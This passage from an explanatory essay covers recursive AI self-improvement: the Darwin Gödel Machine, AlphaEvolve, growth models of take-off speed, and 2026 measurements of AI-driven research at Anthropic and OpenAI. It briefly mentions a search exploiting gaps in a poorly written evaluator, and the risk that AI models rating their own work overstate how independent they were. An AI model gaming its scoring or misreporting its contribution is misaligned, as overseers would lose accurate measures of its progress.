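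The Polyglot scores also show how a fixed test can overstate a self-improving system's progress. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many agents on a small test favours those that were lucky on it. Most of the remaining gain was real, because the agent developed only on SWE-bench still scored 28.9% on Polyglot. Less carried over in the other direction, as the agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

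The most important result for take-off is a comparison between the full DGM and a version in which the original agent makes all the changes and never benefits from them. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full DGM kept improving. This is evidence that the DGM became better at improving agents as well as at programming. It also suggests that Eurisko was held back partly by a lack of knowledge. Eurisko's edits to its control code always produced bugs, whereas a language model that has learned from a vast amount of code can often make a sensible change to a large program.

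Zhang and colleagues ended the DGM's runs after 80 agents and left open whether longer runs would have improved it further. They say the DGM is limited by its underlying model and still fell short of the best private systems of the time.

Its successors, including the hyperagents of 2026, mostly change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two others. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole clade, Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This is a better way to look for good improvers, because the highest-scoring agent may not have the best-performing descendants. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience. None of these changes lets the agent improve the language model.

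### AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's experiments

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar search to problems that people choose. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program, and usually writes the evaluator that scores each attempt. A language model proposes changes to the better programs, and the search keeps the new versions that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used it to find new mathematical constructions, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and faster matrix multiplication among its other uses.

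Multiplying matrices takes up much of the work of training a language model. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so it can benefit from this gain, but only after staff train the next model. If every new model allowed another 1% cut, training would be less than 10% shorter after ten generations.

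AlphaEvolve automates the search for an answer, but people still have to work out what to ask for, which is a larger part of the work than it sounds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the evaluator is badly written, the search can exploit whatever the scoring overlooks, as happened with the Traveller rules.

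Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a smaller version in 2026. He gave an AI agent written instructions and a script for training a small language model. The agent changes the script, trains the model for about five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the result improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it undoes it. VentureBeat reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found roughly 20 that also helped larger models. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

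In a similar contest, people had cut the training time of a GPT-2 model from 45 minutes to 3 by May 2025, through 21 successive records that averaged about 12% each. Karpathy started from a different script, so the comparison isn't exact, but his agent's improvement over two days seems to have been about as large as one of those records. That is impressive for an agent running unattended, but it's unclear whether the agent could have made twenty more improvements of that size.

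Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the methods Lambert remembers from his doctorate. Fortune (2026) points out that AutoML tends to rely on random or evolutionary changes, whereas Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that some of the older methods were much weaker. He is probably right, but a stronger search method doesn't make his experiment recursive. The agent improves a small model that does none of the research, and the agent itself doesn't become more capable during the experiment.

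### Why a better score is not yet a loop

These systems differ in how far their gains reach the part that finds the improvements:

| System | What improves | What finds the improvements | Whether the gain reaches the finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Designs, concepts and heuristics | Heuristics, with Lenat's daily help | Sometimes |
| Gödel machine | Any part of its code, in theory | A proof searcher | In theory |
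| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and methods | The agent, with a fixed language model | Partly |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for tasks people choose | A language model and a search routine | Only through a later model |
| Karpathy's experiments | A training script | A separate AI agent | No |

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to a working loop, but its scores can't show whether the loop would sustain itself. Going from 20% to 50% means that the agent solves two and a half times as many tasks, not that it finds improvements two and a half times as fast. Scores on a fixed test also have to level off near 100%, so even an accelerating system would look as if it were slowing down. Training time can in principle keep halving, but a shorter training time doesn't show who or what will find the next reduction.

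Zhang and colleagues' comparison covers a whole run, so it shows that self-modification helped, but not whether it helped more as the run went on. A direct test would give the first agent and the latest one the same program to improve, with the same language model and the same amount of computing. If the latest agent improved the program more, it would be the better improver. Repeating the test every twenty generations would show whether the latest agent's advantage was growing, holding steady or fading.

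Each round of self-improvement would take longer if the system also retrained its own language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future version of the DGM rewrite its model's training script, which they left out because training takes so much computing power. The DGM could produce an agent in about eight hours because it changed only the program around the model, whereas training a new large model would take weeks or months.

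## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

A better model does more research, but research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Whether a self-improving system speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. We can't tell which is stronger from the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores, and Lambert put no figures on the losses he described. Economists use an equation to compare the same two effects in human research, and most of the recent attempts to calculate how a take-off would go adapt it to AI.

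### The standard model

In this model, the quantity that grows is software efficiency, *A*, which measures how much a developer can get out of fixed hardware. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed to train an equally good model, *A* has tripled. Such gains also matter commercially. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* links them to the question of how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute.

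The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the model from its starting point, an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The steps are these, with ^ meaning "to the power of":

1. Software efficiency rises at the rate d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β), where *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is.
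2. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. Researchers who work at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so Ord takes λ to be 1 at most. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.52 times as fast.
3. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate to 0.76 of what it was, unless the staff grows.
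4. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. Twice the efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the compute available.
5. Putting this into the first equation gives d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β).

With human researchers, progress slows down unless the laboratory keeps hiring. With AI researchers, each doubling of *A* also doubles the workforce. In the example, the larger workforce multiplies the pace by 1.52 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.76, so the pace rises by about 15%. More generally, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

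The literature uses *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on *A* in step 5, which is 1 + λ − β. Most of the empirical work, including that of Chan and colleagues, uses it for λ divided by β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, Ord's *r* is 1.2 and the other is 1.5. The difference is easy to miss because the two nearly coincide when β is close to 1, as it is in the averages that Chan and colleagues use. From here on, *r* means λ divided by β.

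In that sense, *r* is the return to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and each doubling of *A* divides it by 2^β. When both grow steadily, these effects cancel, so *A* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort, and *r* equals λ/β. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of *A* needs only two-thirds of a doubling in labour to keep the pace constant. Under full automation, labour doubles whenever *A* does, so progress accelerates.

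Here is an illustration with invented values, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months:

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | The eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 times | 23 months | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The same | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.15 times | 81 months | 16 months |

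Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, this takes just under two years and the pace quadruples. In the bottom row, where the two exponents are swapped, the same progress takes nearly seven years and the pace falls to a quarter of what it was. Even with an *r* below 1, then, AI can keep improving AI and bring about large changes, though not a runaway.

The value of *r* shows only whether progress accelerates. How strongly it accelerates depends on λ − β. For example, *r* is 1.5 both when λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6 and when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2. Ten doublings take 19 months in the first case and 30 months in the second, so two people who agree on *r* can still expect quite different take-offs.

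The model also leaves out increases in intelligence. It describes a growing number of equally able researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of greater numbers and greater intelligence. That is reasonable if extra researchers are as useful as the model assumes. But Chan and colleagues point out that many mediocre researchers may not achieve what one genius can. In that case, the model could overstate the benefit of adding researchers and understate the benefit of making them more able.

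### Estimates of the returns

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to measure *r* from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They estimated research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and measured the results of that effort with existing estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. They then worked out which values of λ and β fitted both.

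Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, and language models have the highest, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the model and data are sound) is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade.

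These intervals don't account for uncertainty in the data. The estimates of software progress give a single average rate for each field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was constant. The paper counts also don't match the work that produced the results. For example, many language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by computer vision research, but the count for language models leaves out that research. Adding all the computer vision papers would bring in much irrelevant work.

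Some errors probably make *r* look too low. Academic research has grown more slowly than the companies' research, so an estimate based on the companies alone overstates how fast effort has grown and understates how much progress each increase in effort produced. Most estimates also omit improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools.

Rising compute has the opposite effect. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore have required growing hardware, and hardware would hardly grow during a take-off driven by software alone.

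Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which replaces the paper counts with OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Converted to yearly multiples, their inputs for the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are as follows:

- OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year.
- Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year.
- The efficiency of training language models grew about 3-fold a year.

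They gave compute two-thirds of the weight in the research effort and staff one-third. The weights are based on OpenAI's 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, adjusted for staff who don't do research and for pay in shares. With these numbers, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

The weights cause a more serious problem. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill say this assumption requires dividing all the estimates of *r* by three. The central estimates based on paper counts then fall to between 0.4 and about 0.6, and only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

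This correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu's two baseline estimates lie on either side of 1, so the true penalty could be smaller or larger. Even accurate paper counts therefore can't show that a software explosion would happen. That depends mainly on how much AI researchers could achieve without more hardware.

Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, and they treat compute as a separate obstacle on which the evidence is mixed. They acknowledge that past growth in compute may have inflated the estimates of *r*. Treating the obstacles separately makes the argument easier to follow, but it also makes the first conclusion sound stronger than it is. The evidence for both comes from the same history, and nobody has yet distinguished the researchers' contribution from the hardware's.

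The equation may also not apply to a take-off at all. Jones wrote it for whole economies, in which research staff and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas a take-off might multiply the research workforce many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it would allow infinitely many researchers to make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, some experiments have to finish before anyone can think of the next ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which a sudden increase in researchers achieves little until software quality has risen too, but its values are harder to estimate.

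Ho and Whitfill would like to replace much of this inference with experiments. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and see how many useful ideas each group finds. It could also measure how much software progress comes from better training data, since the data might be harder to improve without outside help. They admit that testing a method at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one, so only a few laboratories, the ones that most need the answer, could do it.

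### How fast the pace could rise

If the estimates of *r* are right, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues reach this figure in four steps:

1. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.
2. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency makes progress 1.31 times as fast, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.
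3. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to rise tenfold.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software progress alone now takes to double training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three demanding conditions: AI does all the research from the first day, *r* stays as high as it was in the past, and neither compute nor anything else slows progress.

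The first step is the weakest. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should keep the speedup below two. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. They say their data can't determine λ and β separately, and they hope the ratio between them is still about right. But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between them, which the data can't determine. With the same *r*, reaching a tenfold pace would take 23 months if λ were 1 and about three years if it were 0.6.

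Chan and colleagues make one cautious assumption, that progress starts at today's pace. Full automation could add millions of AI researchers almost at once, so the first doubling might take much less than 4.5 months. If it took one month, every later doubling would be proportionally shorter, and the tenfold rise would take about four months.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates a slower acceleration in its rough note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace doubles, compared with about 2.6 times implied by the averages in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The true number could be as low as two or above ten. With five doublings and the same starting pace, the tenfold rise would take about 31 months.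 With two doublings it would take 14 months, and with ten it would take five years.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) extends their work and gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. This is a more modest forecast than a tenfold pace. Because nobody can measure λ and β well, a probability of this kind is more useful than a predicted date.

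### When the curve becomes vertical

In the first row of the illustrative table, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only about 31 months. At that point the equation gives an infinite *A*, and its graph rises towards a vertical line called a vertical asymptote. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People in the field think the equation may describe part of the rise well, until some limit takes over. But Ord shows that the asymptote comes from two assumptions, and that it mostly disappears when those assumptions are changed.

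If we assume that the rate of improvement depends on a fixed power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this need not be true of other equations, such as one in which d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* × log *A*. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the population grew, because they learned from one another. Growth would then accelerate forever without reaching an asymptote.

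A simplified case shows how that is possible. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, the second takes half of that, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time has no limit, because the doubling times don't shrink quickly enough. Growth without an asymptote can still be very fast over the range that matters to people. By the time the illustrative example reached its asymptote at 31 months, software in this second case would have doubled more than a thousand times, which is far beyond anything physics could allow.

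The other assumption is that every improvement takes effect at once. In fact, AI improves in steps, because the AI researchers get better only when a new model replaces them. Ord therefore works with the generation time. He proves that growth has a vertical asymptote only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.
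- The gains don't shrink so quickly that their total stays below some limit.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* of the time that the first took. Infinitely many generations would then take forever, so there would be no asymptote, even if each generation multiplied the AI's ability by an ever larger number. If the times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, an asymptote becomes possible even with small and diminishing gains.

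A fixed or minimum generation time therefore rules out an asymptote. In the illustrative example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, suppose AI researchers keep finding better methods but become more productive only when a new model arrives, once every three months. Software efficiency then passes a thousand times its starting level with the tenth new model, after 30 months, compared with 23 months in the original version. At 30 months, efficiency is about 1,800 times its starting level, whereas the original version, by then close to its asymptote, would have reached nearly 50 million times.

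The delay therefore changes the earlier part of the rise by only a few months, but completely changes the end. It gives little reason to worry less about what happens over two years. It matters much more to a forecast in which AI goes from somewhat beyond human ability to almost unlimited ability in a few weeks.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they shrink for a while and then reach a minimum, and each generation improves *A* by about the same percentage, he expects several phases:

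1. People do the research, and *A* grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generations can't get any shorter, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. *A* approaches some limit, such as the best that the hardware or the training data allow, and levels off.

He warns that this could still be dangerous. If AI research ran ten times as fast, even with no further acceleration, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

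An observer also could not easily tell which path a laboratory was on. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, this would suggest an approaching vertical asymptote under the standard model. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the curve would never reach one. Whether a curve becomes vertical depends on its whole future course, so no measurement over a limited period can prove it or rule it out. By the same reasoning, Ord treats an estimate of increasing returns as only limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall.

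The measure itself can also mislead. Suppose an AI goes from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, and then to one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 100 to 10,000, and becomes infinite if the AI stops making mistakes. Yet the share of those tasks it gets right has risen only from 99% to 100%, and it may still be unable to do other tasks.

### Training time and how to shorten it

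Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement required a new model, and training runs could not overlap, a laboratory could complete at most four rounds of improvement a year.

That is hard to reconcile with a pace ten times today's. During a three-month run, researchers would make as much progress as they now make in two and a half years, and none of it would reach the AI until a later run. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after it reaches ten times today's. Those two months are shorter than a single training run, so something in the calculation would have to change long before the pace became infinite.

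Long training runs limit the speed of a take-off, but they may also make each step more abrupt and give developers less warning from weaker models. If methods improve quickly and models arrive slowly, each model is much more capable than the one before. People would get fewer chances to study a system of intermediate ability, which Ord considers one of the main dangers of self-improvement.

Developers could shorten training runs by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory normally trains a more capable model with the same compute. It could instead train a model as capable as the previous one with half the compute in half the time. Forethought uses this to estimate how much retraining slows acceleration. If software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast, a sixth doubling can be used to halve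 the training time. The whole loop then runs twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer than it would without retraining.

Retraining matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. The argument also assumes that a laboratory can keep splitting the training work among many chips at once. If some steps have to follow one another, using less compute won't shorten the training run in proportion.

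Forethought also simulated the loop directly. Its simulation starts with an AI that has just taken 30 or 100 days to train, at a time when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the compute then goes into finding better methods and half into training the AI further. These are the number of months it takes software efficiency to become infinite in the simulation:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
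|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The rows also assume different starting speeds, with software initially doubling in half a month in the fastest case and 1.4 months in the slowest. If the first run takes 100 days, the explosion takes more than ten months unless the assumptions are extreme, as they are in the bottom row.

The delay comes from the training the AI has already had. After 60 days, each new unit of compute is four times as effective as it was at the start. But the AI's total training, adjusted for efficiency, has grown by only about 60%, because the original 100 days still make up most of it.

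Software efficiency can become infinite in the simulation only because the simulation retrains the AI continuously, with no minimum delay between an improvement and its use. If each new model needed a separate training run of even a week, Ord's result would apply and efficiency would never become infinite. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the dates.

The simulated delay is also much more than 20%, because the simulation begins with long runs and fast research. In the simpler calculation, laboratories automate gradually and shorten their runs as they go. They may not do so in time. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2025 forecast that the largest training runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027, which suggests that they would keep getting longer until then.

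Developers can improve an AI without training a new model. They can train an existing one further, give it better tools, or change the program that organises its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's eight-hour generations used the last method. Ord thinks such short loops will soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same, because each loop improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

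Running a model more cheaply also takes effect almost at once, because the laboratory can start more copies as soon as it installs the new method. No other improvement fits the assumption that *L* = *C* × *A* as well. But the existing estimates of *r* measure training efficiency, and a gain in training efficiency produces a better researcher only after somebody trains a new model. So the calculation of 17 months uses returns estimated from training but assumes that improvements take effect as fast as cuts in running costs do. Nobody knows whether the returns to research on running costs are similar. A laboratory could find out from its own records by comparing how much work it has put into reducing those costs with how far they have fallen on the same hardware.

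## How much AI research AI now does, and whether progress has sped up

Most calculations of how a take-off would go start from the day when AI does all the research. In 2026 AI does part of it, and laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much. Those figures measure three different things:

- *The share of the work* is the portion of the code, or of the research tasks, that AI does.
- *The speed-up of researchers* is how many times as much people get done with AI as they would without it.
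- *The speed-up of AI progress* is how many times as fast the models themselves improve.

AI's share of the research work can rise steeply while AI progress barely speeds up. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 40 hours of writing code. If an AI writes 80% of the code instantly, it saves 32 hours, but the researcher needs 10 more hours to check it. The project now takes 78 hours, so the researcher works about 1.3 times as fast. Research also needs compute, and faster coding doesn't provide more of it. If staff count for a third of the research effort and compute for two-thirds, the weights that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, total effort rises by only 9%, and the models improve at most about 9% faster.

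The wait for the next model widens the difference, because a company can count AI-written code at once.

### Merged code and "led" research at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude models wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its working programs, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that each engineer at the company merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

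If engineers produce eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes four fifths of it, the remaining fifth is 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so engineers may still write as much code themselves as they did then. Some of the extra code presumably does things they never had time for, which were probably less important, so eight times as much code is worth a good deal less than eight times as much research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that human code review has become the constraint, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

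In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates research and development tasks on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the definitions of the two levels in between that matter most, with the results for August:

- At AL3, AI "collaborates", which means that it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. Over 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at this level or higher.
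- At AL4, AI "leads", which means that it does most of a task from start to finish after one high-level instruction, while a person supervises. This was true of 26% of the work.

No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Accounts differ on when the rise to 26% began. Chan and colleagues start from 1% in March. Anthropic's own account starts in February, when the share was less than 1% according to Raj and other reporters who covered its post. The two versions are compatible, and in both the share grew more than 25-fold within about half a year.

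Growth that fast doesn't require an equally fast rise in ability. Suppose many tasks take six hours, and a model can work for five before somebody has to correct it. A model that can work for six and a half hours is only moderately better, but it moves all those tasks from "collaborates" to "leads". Any measure that counts the work above a threshold will jump like this after a moderate improvement if a lot of work was just below the threshold.

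Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk and that no standard method exists yet. A model that underestimates how much help it needed would inflate the share. The index is still more informative than a count of lines of code, because it required a definition of "leads". But until outsiders rate a sample of the same tasks, the direction of the trend deserves more confidence than the 26% figure.

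### How far the agents get without help

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and decide what to study. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The time people spend on this reduces the time the system saves.

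OpenAI has made heavy use of such agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a company statement from July that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't say what share it reached, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

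Companies judge most of this work themselves, so an independent test is valuable even if it is small. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test. It used two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have picked up the answers from a published paper. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the agents' papers and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

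Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. If agents produced acceptable work half the time, they would fail both attempts one time in four. If they succeeded nine times out of ten, they would fail both only one time in a hundred, so the result is evidence against the idea that agents can already be relied on for open-ended research. The original authors also knew how they would have answered the question, and may have been hard to please.

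The way the agents failed fits the rest of the evidence. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but have low success rates on complex debugging. Models are getting better at some kinds of judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its models from 2025 did better 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues also mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops usually accept less finished work than the conference itself.

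Engineering takes up many of the hours in a research project, so agents that are good at it can quickly take over a large share of the work. They help much less with deciding whether the result is worth having, and a badly chosen project can waste all the time they saved.

### What staff say about their own speed

Nearly all the evidence on how much faster researchers work with AI is self-reported. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects the main estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 reported getting 1.4 to 2 times as much done with AI. Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported about a fourfold gain. In October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express'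 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls, respondents put little effort into them, and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. A researcher who says "12 times" may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or counting work that would never have been worth doing by hand. Another reason for distrust is an influential 2025 trial, which found that AI had made experienced open-source developers slower.

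Still, even large personal gains would have a much smaller effect on research as a whole. If staff again count for a third of the effort, a true fourfold gain would raise the total by about 60%, and a twelvefold gain would multiply it by about 2.3. Like Ho and Whitfill's correction, this assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and the effect would be smaller if experiments were the bottleneck. An employee's estimate of "12 times" for personal gains and an outside observer's estimate of "about twice" for research as a whole could therefore both be plausible, although the polls are too weak to establish the first number.

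### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on the pace of AI progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

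The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-defined tasks are improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

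METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Its interviews suggest that AI contributes mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. AI then made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than a doubling. Public discussion often confuses comparing today's pace with last year's and comparing it with what the pace would be without AI.

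Anthropic's own claims were about the second comparison. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August Risk Report the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's figures are roughly consistent with that. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk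 Report* (2026), METR also says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Published estimates of the speed-up rose over the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, and then METR's 1.9. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, so the rise is not evidence of a further acceleration within a few weeks. The Indian Express describes three of these models, whose training ended between July and October. A trend over a single year contains few models, so the latest ones affect it strongly. Thezvi concedes that, with the public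 models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate otherwise stayed the same.

Several other things could make the doubling smaller than it looks:

- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, as Lorica reports. Some of the acceleration may therefore be particular to Anthropic. But outsiders usually see other companies' models only on release, which could also hide an acceleration there.
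- The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has an advantage at improving exactly those. Progress on vaguer work may have sped up less.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the rise is a return to normal.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions also mean that nobody outside can check the 80%, the number that matters most for take-off. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions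 matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A surprising result from one company needs confirmation from a second, but the surprise makes it unlikely that METR simply found what it expected.

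METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It said that it had no confidence in this conclusion, and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

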